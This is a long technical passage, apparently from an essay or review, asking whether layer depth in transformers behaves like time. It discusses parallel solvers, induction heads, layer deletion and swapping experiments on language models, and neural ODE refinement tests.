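Song and colleagues prove that this method reaches the sequential result in at most as many rounds as there are steps. The example needs all three rounds, so it gains nothing. The method does better when many steps depend mainly on much earlier ones. In a simulation that ignored the overheads of running in parallel, it cut the estimated time for a DenseNet, an image classifier with direct connections between distant layers, from 0.0279 to 0.0131 seconds. Each DenseNet layer formally depends on the one before it, but many of the learned connections are weak enough to ignore. The method helps less with ResNets, whose layers add their results to a running vector much as a transformer's do.

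A faster approach combines linear steps before their inputs are known. For example, halving a number and adding 1, then doing both again, is the same as dividing by 4 and adding 1.5. A machine can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a chain of *T* linear steps takes a number of rounds proportional to log *T*.

In 2023, two groups applied this idea to non-linear networks. Lim, Zhu and colleagues presented DEER in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, and Danieli, Sarabia and colleagues presented DeepPCR in *DeepPCR*. Both methods guess all the values, replace each step with a linear approximation around its guess, solve the resulting chain in parallel, and repeat from the improved guesses.

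Lim and colleagues used the method on recurrent networks, which read a sequence by updating one state at each position, and evaluated them up to a thousand times faster. Danieli and colleagues applied it to layers and, in the best case, cut the time for one forward pass through a very deep MLP from 0.55 seconds to 0.015. But the method was only faster beyond about 128 layers, it used more memory, and the speedup shrank as the layers became wider. The language models mentioned so far are poor candidates for it because they have between 16 and 80 layers and use vectors thousands of numbers long.

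The number of repetitions such a method needs depends on the chain. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) proves that each repetition makes at least one more value correct, starting from the beginning of the chain. Bellen and Zennaro published this result in 1989, as Gonzalez acknowledges. If small errors shrink along the chain, the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of its length. If errors grow, the method may be no better than going step by step.

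For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, 30,000 steps took 30,000 repetitions. A stable companion system that received measurements of the Lorenz system needed only 3. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) also reports that DEER breaks down on unstable dynamics. *ParaRNN* (2025) nevertheless trained recurrent language models with up to 7 billion parameters in parallel.

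Researchers have tried to do the same with the layers of transformers. *Layer-Parallel Training of Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a method that cuts a network into chunks of layers and processes them at the same time. A coarser version of the network, with fewer steps, then carries corrections from one end to the other. Jiang and colleagues apply this method to transformers and accept small errors in return for speed.

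They trained a 128-layer version of BERT, an older language model, on four GPUs. Training with approximate values went well at first, but later the errors made it diverge from ordinary training and then stagnate. At around the 70,000th batch of data, their warning signal showed that extra repetitions had stopped helping. Training recovered when they switched to exact, layer-by-layer computation at that point.

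The small linear example matters more than the speedups for judging claims about stages. A machine that has combined the three steps into "divide by 8 and add 1.75" can get from 4 to 2.25 without computing 3 or 2.5. According to the previous section, if B needs A's result, A has to run before B on any machine that computes the result correctly. That rule holds for machines that follow the arrows as drawn, but it can fail for a machine that reaches the same output by another algorithm.

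Even then, changing the rule for step 1 changes the value after step 3, but changing the rule for step 3 doesn't change the value after step 1. This asymmetry holds for every solver that converges to the right answer. So the values depend on one another as before, but different activities produce them. Machamer and colleagues require an activity behind every arrow, so by their standard the solver is a different mechanism for the same result.

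### A case where one stage has to come first

Avoiding some orders takes a lot of resources. In the induction heads task, the network has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the final token and predict the token that followed it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example "baebcabebdea", which ends in *a*. The previous *a*, at position 6, is followed by *b*, so the answer is *b*.

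Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer networks learn to do this with two attention heads in sequence. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each are enough, without MLPs. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it, so position 7 now holds "*b*, preceded by *a*". In the second layer, the final position attends to positions whose preceding token was *a*. Positions 3 and 7 both match, and the head has to favour the later one. It copies the *b* from position 7 to the final position.

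The second head can search for "preceded by *a*" only if an earlier layer has written this information. In the first layer, later positions can read only information based on position 7's own token and place in the text, not on its neighbour. The necessary arrow therefore runs from layer 1 at position 7 to layer 2 at position 12. A token-by-token schedule fills these two cells far apart in time, and a layer-by-layer schedule fills them in consecutive rounds, but both fill the cell at position 7 first.

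*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a single layer can't do the task unless the network is exponentially larger than a two-layer network that can. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) adds that the size of a one-layer network must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Any network of practical size therefore needs the two stages, though they aren't logically necessary.

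A proof that some number of layers is sufficient is weaker evidence of how many stages a task needs. For a harder version of the task, in which the next token depends on several preceding ones, an earlier construction used three layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then showed that two are sufficient, so the earlier construction was not evidence that three stages are necessary.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a two-layer network to 99.99% accuracy on a task of this kind, then removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while holding the second layer's activity fixed. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first-layer heads mattered, if at all, through what they supplied to the second layer. This experiment alone doesn't establish that the second layer needed them, since its activity was held fixed, but the size proofs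 make that the likely explanation.

Longer chains of lookups show that the wording of a task can overstate how many successive stages a network needs. In the two-hop version, the network repeats the lookup from the *b* at position 7. The last *b* before it, at position 4, is followed by *c*, so the answer is *c*. Eight hops don't need eight successive stages, because at every position the network can combine two single hops into a double hop, then two double hops into a quadruple one. The depth it needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. The same trick speeds up the solvers.

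### Is depth a kind of time?

One answer is that dependency order is the only temporal order anyone needs. The LessWrong post *The residual stream has a geometry of time* takes a similar approach, describing a "depth-time axis" that runs through the layers and a second axis of "sequence-time". Lamport gives this answer some support in the introduction to *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, where he describes time as derived from "the more basic concept of the order in which events occur".

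This answer works for the induction circuit, where the order holds on every ordinary schedule and explains why one layer is not enough. It works less well for "sequence-time". When the text already exists, information can only flow from earlier tokens to later ones, but a machine can compute the positions within a layer in any order. The answer also doesn't distinguish a pass of 0.74 milliseconds from one of 1.3 milliseconds. Lamport's events happen on actual machines. His paper also covers physical clocks and how far apart they can drift, so he did not treat order as the whole of time.

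A more minimal answer is that depth is only an order of function composition, and that only the hardware operates in time. The University of Otago's *COSC441 Concurrent Programming* illustrates the distinction with the expression *f*(*g*(), *h*()). Both *g* and *h* have to finish before *f* starts, but C doesn't specify which of them runs first. The solvers are the best evidence for this view because they keep the composition of the steps but don't evaluate them in the usual order.

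This view is right about the network as a piece of mathematics, but it leaves out the activities that a mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe. A mechanism consists of parts that do something, while a mathematical function contains no activities. It can be true that 2.25 is the third value in a chain even if no machine ever computes the chain. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject of a sentence, they intervened in actual runs of a model and watched the output change. Claims based on such experiments are about runs, which take place in time.

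The remaining answer, that depth supplies order but neither rate nor duration, fits the evidence best, with two amendments. First, the order is partial, so it covers only some pairs of steps. Second, the wiring supplies this order only when the machine runs each step after the steps it depends on, as nearly all machines that run language models do. On such a machine, depth also sets a minimum duration, because a pass can't finish until every step on its longest path has run in sequence. How much longer the pass takes depends on memory speed, kernel launches and communication between chips.

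## Testing whether the order of the layers matters

The arrows in the dependency grid show which results a layer can use, but not whether the trained layer uses them. Layer 15, for example, may respond almost entirely to what was already in the residual stream after layer 5. To find out, researchers remove or rearrange some of a trained network's layers without retraining it and measure how much the output changes.

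### What each intervention does

Suppose two neighbouring layers add *A*(*x*) and *B*(*x*) to a vector *x*. In the usual order, the result is

$$x + A(x) + B\bigl(x + A(x)\bigr)$$

If the second layer did not use the first layer's output, the last term would be *B*(*x*), and the result would be a sum that is the same in any order. So the order matters only to the extent that *B*(*x* + *A*(*x*)) differs from *B*(*x*). Researchers look for such differences with six interventions, some of them quite indirect.

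| Intervention | Procedure | What it suggests if little changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a layer | Pass the vector straight from the layer before to the layer after | The network can do without the layer (this says little about order) |
| Swap neighbours | Run layer 11 before layer 10 | The two layers give about the same result in either order |
| Reverse or shuffle a block | Run layers 10 to 20 backwards or at random | The output needs no long chain of steps inside the block |
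| Run a block in parallel | Give every layer in the block the same input and average the results | No layer in the block needs another's result |
| Repeat one layer | Replace every layer in the block with a copy of the middle one | The layers all compute much the same function |
| Skip and watch | Delete a layer and measure what each later layer now adds | The later layers make little use of the deleted one |

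Swapping two layers can leave the output unchanged even when the second layer uses the result of the first, so a harmless swap does not show that the layers work independently. Imagine two layers that each move a number halfway towards 8. Starting from 0, the first adds 4 and the second adds 2, which gives 6. Swapping them changes nothing, because they do the same thing. But the second layer adds 2 only because the first has already added 4. If both layers started from 0, each would add 4, and the total would be 8.

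### Short paths and repeated estimates

Two explanations of why a network might still work after its layers are deleted or swapped come from research on residual networks (ResNets), image classifiers that also have a residual stream. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit and colleagues, 2016) proposes the first. If the layers are linear, the formula above splits into the terms *x*, *A*(*x*), *B*(*x*) and *B*(*A*(*x*)). Each term is a path through the network, and *n* layers give 2<sup>*n*</sup> paths, most of which skip some layers. Deleting a layer removes half of the paths, while swapping two neighbours changes only the quarter that pass through both. On this view, the network works like a group of shallow networks whose combined output holds up when a few of them are removed.

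*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports this account with a 14-layer network that has ten residual functions side by side in each block. This network misclassified 6.42% of the images in a standard test, compared with 6.61% for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. But these networks were parallel from the start of training. The result shows that the task doesn't require 110 successive steps, but it doesn't show whether the 110-layer network uses them.

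Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offered the other explanation in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They proposed that successive layers in a group repeatedly refine estimates of the same features instead of each computing a new representation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes language models similarly. The top-ranked predictions in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which serve as statistical guesses, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

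The two explanations differ on whether the layers must work one after another. Members of a committee can all work at once. Layers that refine an estimate may work in a different order, as in the halving example, but each one still needs an up-to-date estimate.

### Rearranging the middle layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the widest set of these interventions, mainly on Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They left the first and last few layers in place and altered progressively larger blocks in the middle. Performance declined gradually when they reversed or shuffled the block, and either change did less damage than skipping it. So the layers were still useful when their input came from different layers than in training.

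Shuffling also did less damage than reversing, which suggests that order matters somewhat even here. A random shuffle leaves about half of the pairs of layers in their original order, while reversing leaves none.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did more harm than any other change, including leaving them out. The middle layers of Llama2-7B therefore seem to share a format but do different jobs. The paper's title compares the layers to a line of painters who can all read the same canvas, although one specializes in birds and another in wheels.

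The parallel run is harder to interpret. It did less damage than skipping but more than reversing, and performance improved considerably when Sun and colleagues fed the averaged result back through the same block three times. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only once others have done their part, as the wheel painter needs to see the body of a car first. A simpler explanation may be that averaging the outputs of ten layers keeps only a tenth of their combined contribution, so about ten rounds would be needed to make up the difference even if the layers were independent. Some of the damage from the parallel run may therefore be unrelated to order.

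Scores fell most steeply on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. They fell less on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. In one example, the parallel version of Llama2-7B set up a shopping problem correctly but then computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on layer order, which is plausible. The length of GSM8K answers may also contribute to the drop, because the model writes each answer over many tokens, every token passes through the altered layers, and a single wrong digit can make the final answer wrong. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because scores also fell steeply on ARC, which has multiple-choice answers.

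Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was more sensitive to changes in layer order. Outside language, *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports that order clearly matters in tabular foundation models, which are networks that make predictions from tables of data. Average accuracy across 60 datasets was 0.806 with the layers in their trained order, 0.682 with the order reversed and 0.650 with the layers shuffled. The trained order beat the reversed one on 56 of the datasets and the shuffled one on 58. Only some trained networks are robust to reordering, so we can't assume that a new one will be.

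### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted individual layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the network, swapping did less harm than deleting. But disturbing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in the Pythia models but not in GPT-2.

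Lad and colleagues use these results and other measurements to propose four stages of inference. In *detokenization*, the early layers combine tokens into words and names, and attend mostly to the preceding few tokens. In *feature engineering*, the network builds information about meaning but makes little progress towards a prediction. *Prediction ensembling* starts around the midpoint, where neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common. Their number peaks about 85% of the way through the network. In *residual sharpening*, the final layers contain more neurons that lower the probabilities of particular tokens, and these adjust how confident the prediction is.

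Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that the pattern is an average over many kinds of token. Two neighbouring layers nearly always belong to the same proposed stage, so swapping them hardly tests whether the stages have to come in this order. Most of the evidence for the sequence comes from where in the network each kind of activity is common. To meet the mechanists' standard, researchers would also need to show that the third stage uses the features built in the second.

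### Whether harder problems use more depth

If layers act as successive steps, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* with the most direct of the six interventions. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed, relative to its normal size. In the notation above, this measures how far *B*(*x* + *A*(*x*)) differs from *B*(*x*).

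Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers did, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. It affected the output just as much, though, so the second-half layers seem to contribute to the output largely independently of one another. Skipping them at earlier tokens also had almost no effect on how the network processed later tokens, so they don't seem to compute intermediate results for use at later tokens. Researchers call the part of the network whose layers build on one another its *effective depth*.

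Csordás and colleagues then compared maths problems graded by difficulty and factual questions that require different numbers of steps. The depth at which layers mattered did not increase with difficulty or the number of steps. They also trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of a Qwen model from those of a smaller one with fewer layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more, smaller steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also concludes that most layers do not build new abstractions from earlier ones. It estimates that the part of a model's prediction error due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would about halve that part.

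Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Effective depth stayed a fairly constant fraction of total depth. It was no greater for competition maths than for common-sense questions, nor was it greater in models trained to write long chains of thought.

The measurements are less reliable than these conclusions suggest. Hu and colleagues used three definitions of effective depth, which placed it 73%, 91% and 94% of the way up the 32-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K. By one of these definitions, the effective depth of a small reasoning model was 75% on common-sense questions, 7% on GSM8K and 89% on competition maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

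In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected that loose definitions of difficulty and averaging over many answer tokens had hidden a real effect. They generated short family stories in which the model must combine two to ten relationships to reach a one-word answer such as "grandson". They then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the vectors at each layer. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

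In a second experiment, Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story and copied single vectors from the original run into the altered run, to find where in the network information moved between words. In longer stories, this movement generally spanned a wider range of layers. The paper describes the evidence from these ordinary models as limited, but the effect was clearer after training on the task. When all their weights were trained, GPT-2 and Pythia models reached the answers to longer chains at later layers. They also lost their general ability to model language, so competing demands on the layers may be one reason why ordinary models show the effect so weakly. Csordás and colleagues also found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps. The architecture evidently permits successive steps, but ordinary training often fails to produce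 them.

Longer tasks may use more of the network too. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) skipped layers while models worked through tasks with several rounds of tool use. In the first round, few layers depended strongly on one another. By the fourth, dependencies extended through almost the whole depth of Qwen3-30B. However, their index is the largest change at any position in the text, and later rounds contain more text, so the index would tend to rise even if the model processed each position as before.

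Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for sequences of layers that would answer each maths problem correctly. These sequences, or "programs", could skip some layers and repeat others. Of the problems that a model already answered correctly, 71.9% had a shorter program that also worked. Qwen3-8B could solve 42.3% of the easiest problems with the standard sequence and 92.4% with the best program found. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports gains of 31 to 68 percentage points across six models.

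These figures overstate what the models can do, because the search counts a program as valid if its answer is right. Among many altered networks, some will hit on the right answer by luck. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to choose a program without knowing the answer, and it still improved accuracy. For the question of order, the more interesting result is the form of the successful programs. They consisted mostly of short runs of neighbouring layers, each repeated at most once, and long jumps were rare. Many layers may be unnecessary for a given problem, but the ones that remain do best in roughly their trained order. (Networks designed to repeat their layers come up in a later section.)

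### Why a surviving answer proves little

All of these experiments report averages, which can hide cases where order is essential. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) copied layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 model into one another's places and measured the change in the output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For layers 4 and 6, the average divergence over 100 prompts was 0.042, which counts as very similar, but the divergence on the worst prompt was 1.00.

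Tasks that need one result before another may also be too rare to affect an average. For example, a model may have to identify a person from one fact before it can recall another fact about them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports, however, that models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens barely developed this ability within a single pass. The induction circuit described earlier shows that one kind of prediction can require two steps in a fixed order, even if other predictions do not.

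Redundancy can also hide a dependency. The Claude model that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so breaking the two-step path might not change the answer, even if the model had been using it. Lad and colleagues also point to research on self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of earlier ones. A network that compensates when a layer is removed may still have relied on that layer when it was running normally.

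Failures are also ambiguous, because a layer that has moved receives vectors unlike any it received in training. It may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the input contains everything the layer needs. Sun and colleagues found signs of this when they removed layers from Llama2-7B and then fine-tuned it on science questions. The fine-tuning recovered some of the lost performance as long as fewer than 30% of the layers were missing. Repeating the centre layer seems to do so much harm partly because it pushes the vectors outside the range that the later layers can handle.

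Two tests of whether layers are interchangeable can disagree. Garcia distinguishes replacing one layer with a copy of another from exchanging the two, which keeps both but changes their order. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen by the exchange test did several times less damage than removing layers chosen by the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests worked equally well. A claim that layers are interchangeable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention, the model and the task.

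A harmless swap shows that the network could have reached the same output with its layers in another order, but not what each layer used in the original run. Similarly, if someone can lay a table by putting out either the plates or the glasses first, that doesn't mean they put out both at once yesterday. Skipping a layer and observing the later ones gives better evidence of what each layer used in the original run.

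### Which layers are successive stages

Exchanging whole blocks of layers is a better test of stages than swapping neighbouring layers, because it can put a later stage before an earlier one. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, did this with a 24-layer model of 1.7 billion parameters. Swapping single layers had little effect except near the input. Swapping larger blocks did increasing damage, and swapping eight-layer blocks in the middle of the network reduced performance to the level of random guessing. Each block kept its internal order, so the damage came from changing the order of the blocks. Reversing four consecutive layers in the later part of the same network did comparatively little damage.

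Training can change this pattern. Kapl and colleagues also studied models that start with few layers and grow during training by copying four layers at a time from the middle. Swapping four-layer blocks disrupted these models much less than the conventional model, but they were very sensitive to reversing layers across the boundary between two blocks. The blocks had become partly interchangeable, while the layers within each block had taken on distinct roles.

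In a conventionally trained language model, the first layer or two form an early stage that nearly everything afterwards depends on. The rest of the first half also works in successive steps, but these are spread over groups of layers, and neighbouring layers within a group can often be swapped. Most of the second half behaves more like a sum of separate contributions to the prediction, at least on the tasks tested so far. In many models, the last layer or two also have a distinct role, because they prepare the vector for output and no later layers can correct what they do.

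The claim about Apple is reasonably compatible with this pattern because its dependent steps, enriching the subject in early layers and extracting the fact in later ones, are far apart in the network. A claim that layer 30 performs one step and layer 31 performs the next would need an experiment on those two layers.

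## Checking whether depth behaves like continuous time

Swapping neighbouring layers in the middle of a language model often does little harm. Perhaps each layer makes only a small adjustment, and a group of layers carries out one gradual process. The boundaries between layers would then be as artificial as those between the stages of the sodium channel. Some researchers take this idea literally and replace the layer number with a continuous variable *t*, which they often call time. They then describe the network with a differential equation like those Goldbeter wrote for the fruit fly's clock. Whether a particular network fits such a description can be tested.

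### A layer as one step of Euler's method

A differential equation *dx/dt* = *f*(*x*, *t*) gives the rate at which *x* changes. Euler's method approximates the solution by assuming that the rate stays constant over a short interval *h*, so that *x* changes by *h* times its current rate. A layer that adds its result to the residual stream has the same form:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + h\,f(x_\ell, \ell)$$

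Most networks have no explicit *h*, which amounts to setting *h* = 1.

Euler's method can approximate the solution of *dx/dt* = −*x*, starting from *x* = 1, over one unit of *t*. With two steps of 0.5, each step halves *x*, giving 0.25. Four steps give 0.316 and ten give 0.349. The exact answer is 0.368, and the approximation approaches it as the steps get smaller.

Two papers helped establish this view of networks. In *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, Weinan E (2017) suggested using continuous dynamical systems to model the complicated functions that machine learning needs. In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, Haber and Ruthotto (2017) wrote the step size *h* into a residual network and used the theory of differential equations to work out when a forward pass is stable.

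They illustrated the problem with ten identical layers, *h* = 0.1 and vectors of two numbers. One choice of weights drove nearby vectors apart, so a small error in the input would grow. Another shrank every vector towards zero, which erased the differences the network needed to learn from. A third rotated the vectors, which preserved the distances between them and avoided both problems.

The analogy is therefore useful for designing networks, but the matching formula is very weak evidence about whether an existing network's depth behaves like continuous time. Any residual layer fits the formula with *h* = 1, however abruptly the layer changes the vector.

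### Neural ordinary differential equations

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, went further and replaced the stack of layers with the equation. A single network *f* computes the rate of change from the current vector and *t*. A standard solver, a program that takes the starting vector and returns the vector at the end of the interval, runs the model. As it runs, the solver estimates its error and adjusts its steps, and therefore where it evaluates *f*, to stay within a tolerance set by the user.

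Training an ordinary network requires storing the intermediate vectors of the forward pass, because the calculation that adjusts the weights runs back through them. Chen and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method. Let *L* be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and let *a*(*t*) be the amount by which *L* would change if *x*(*t*) changed slightly. This quantity follows its own differential equation:

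$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\,a^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The solver runs this equation backwards from the end of the interval, recomputing *x* along the way, so memory use stays constant no matter how many steps the solver takes.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a model of this kind misclassified 0.42% of the test images with 0.22 million parameters. A comparable residual network misclassified 0.41% with 0.60 million. (Chen and colleagues have since corrected another result. They had reported that the backward pass needed about half as many evaluations as the forward pass, but Vanni and colleagues found in 2026 that this came from a logging bug. The corrected ratio is about 0.8.)

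It isn't obvious what depth means in such a model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of evaluations of *f* can serve as an implicit number of layers. That number depends on the input and the tolerance, and it rose during training even though the form of the equation and the interval stayed the same. An interval of *t* therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computation, let alone a fixed number of milliseconds.

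Continuity also restricts what these models can do. If two trajectories of a well-behaved differential equation meet at the same value of *t*, they are the same trajectory, so trajectories that start apart never meet. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) show in *Augmented Neural ODEs* that no such equation acting on a single number can send 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, because the two paths would have to cross. When they trained a model on this task, it sent every input to zero, the best compromise available. A residual network can do the task with one layer that adds −2*x* to *x*, since each number jumps to the other side without passing through the values in between.

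To fix this, they added extra coordinates that start at zero. With one extra coordinate, the points 1 and −1 lie in a plane and can swap places by each making a half turn around the origin. Trajectories still never cross, but they can now go around each other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the extra coordinates raised accuracy from 53.7% to 60.6% with the same number of parameters.

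### Refining the step

The layer that flips the sign of a number is a good test case because it is exactly one Euler step of *dx/dt* = −2*x* with *h* = 1. If the network were following that equation, taking more, smaller steps would give nearly the same output.

| Steps over one unit of *t*, from *x* = 1 | *dx/dt* = −*x* | *dx/dt* = −2*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.063 |
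| 10 | 0.349 | 0.107 |
| Exact solution | 0.368 | 0.135 |

The one-layer network outputs −1, while the equation gives 0.135. Refining the step changes even the sign of the answer, so the network depends on its large step and the equation does not describe the network. By contrast, the output of a network that took ten steps of *dx/dt* = −*x* would change by only about 0.02 if the steps were much finer.

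Adding layers refines the step only if each layer contributes proportionally less. Replacing two steps of 0.5 with four steps of 0.25 refines the approximation to the first equation and gives 0.316. Taking four steps of 0.5 runs the equation for twice as long and gives 0.063, a poor estimate of the solution at *t* = 2.

In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) applied this test to neural differential equations. They trained models with a fixed step size, then ran them with smaller steps or more accurate solvers. Models trained with small steps kept their accuracy, but those trained with large steps lost much of theirs because their weights had adapted to the errors of the solver used in training. The threshold between small and large steps varied by dataset and was higher for more accurate solvers.

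One of the datasets came from a differential equation describing a particle that moves with friction through a landscape with three dips. The model has to predict where the particle will come to rest from its starting position and speed. The model's trajectories were smooth with a step of 1/256 but crossed with a step of 1/8, and solutions of a differential equation cannot cross. Training on data from a continuous process therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will behave like one. Even the models that passed the test had learned different dynamics from the particle's. The true equation draws each class towards its own resting point, while the trained model only pushed the classes into different regions.

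When Ott and colleagues used the same step size for training and testing, accuracy did not clearly depend on it. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network follows a continuous process. Their test is also limited because it measures classification accuracy, and a classifier can give the same answer for slightly different vectors. Supporting a claim about a network's intermediate states would require comparing those states as well.

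### Whether trained residual networks approach an equation

Refining a neural differential equation is easy because *f* is defined for every value of *t*. An ordinary residual network has separate weights in each layer, and nothing specifies what would happen between layers 14 and 15. Refining it requires filling these gaps, and there is more than one way to do that.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give an example with *N* layers, each of which adds 1/*N* times the square of its weight. If the weights alternate between 1 and −1, every square is 1 and the network adds 1 in total. A differential equation whose weight moves steadily from 1 to −1 and back adds only 1/3, because the square of the weight averages 1/3. The difference of 2/3 remains however many layers the network has. If one interpolates the layers'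 contributions instead of their weights, the equation adds exactly 1. When neighbouring layers differ this much, there is no particular reason to treat any one equation as the one that the network follows.

The gap shrinks with depth if each layer's contribution is proportional to 1/*N* and the weights change smoothly from layer to layer. Sander and colleagues proved that training preserves this smoothness in networks with linear layers if the weights of neighbouring layers start close together and the initial loss is small.

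They also trained image classifiers whose layers shared weights within each of several groups, then copied those weights into deeper networks with proportionally smaller steps. These networks came close to passing the refinement test. Accuracy stayed above 94.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.25% before the change, and above 72% on the larger ImageNet collection, compared with 73.1%. A standard 101-layer network did not behave as well. When Sander and colleagues ran Euler's method backwards to reconstruct the intermediate vectors of one of its groups, the errors were large enough to make training on ImageNet fail.

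A direct way to test networks with separate weights is to train them at many different depths and see whether the weights approach a smooth curve. Cohen, Cont and colleagues did this in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), with up to 10,321 layers on a small artificial task and fewer layers on images. None of the networks behaved as the theory of neural differential equations assumes, but they departed from it in different ways.

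- Fully connected networks with the smooth activation function tanh (an activation function is the non-linear part of a layer) did develop smooth weights. The theory assumes that a scaling factor in front of each layer shrinks as 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of layers, while the weights inside the layer settle at a fixed size. Here the factor shrank more slowly, at about 1/*L*<sup>0.7</sup>, and the weights shrank as well. For the very small values that result, tanh is almost a straight line, so the limit is a simpler equation in which the rate of change is linear in the vector and tanh no longer appears.
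- With ReLU, an activation function that has a kink at zero, the weights jumped about from layer to layer like the steps of a random walk. These jumps were doing useful work. Smoothing them away made the loss about ten times larger. The better description here is a stochastic differential equation, one with a random term.
- In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, neither kind of equation fitted. A few weights stayed large however many layers the network had.

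The starting weights explain part of this. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) reports that independent random starting weights lead to a stochastic differential equation when each layer's contribution scales with 1/√*L*, while starting weights that vary smoothly with depth lead to an ordinary differential equation when it scales with 1/*L*. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that weights that start out varying smoothly with depth continue to do so for any finite amount of training, assuming a smooth activation function and an idealized version of the usual training method.

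Their experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the smoothness comes with lower accuracy. With GELU, a smooth activation function, networks that started with identical weights in every layer kept smooth weights and reached 79.9% accuracy. Those that started with independent random weights did not become smooth and reached 85.7%. With ReLU, the weights ended up uneven from either start, and accuracy was about 88%. The comparison doesn't show that jumps between layers are themselves beneficial, since the smooth GELU networks also fitted their training images less well, but it gives no reason to expect successful networks to be smooth.

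Language models normally start from independent random weights, so the theorems about smooth starts don't apply to them. The experiments in the previous section give mixed evidence on whether their depth behaves like continuous time anyway. Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth matched best between a smaller and a deeper Qwen model, which is what refinement would produce. But replacing the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of the centre layer did more damage than any other change Sun and colleagues tried. If the layers were successive samples of a slowly changing function, the copies should be tolerable substitutes, at least over short blocks. The finding that error due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers doesn't settle the question, because the error of Euler's method and the squared error of an average of independent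 estimates both shrink this way.

A simple version of the refinement test would run every layer of a language model twice and add half of its contribution each time. If the output hardly changed, each layer's step would be small enough to count as part of a continuous movement. The test would not show whether neighbouring layers do similar things.

### Tokens as particles

A language model processes many vectors together, and attention makes them depend on one another. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, therefore treat the tokens as particles that attract one another, with depth as time. In their main simplified model, each token's vector *x<sub>i</sub>* has length one, so it is a point on a sphere, and it moves according to

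$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j} e^{\beta\langle x_i,\,x_j\rangle}\,x_j\right)$$

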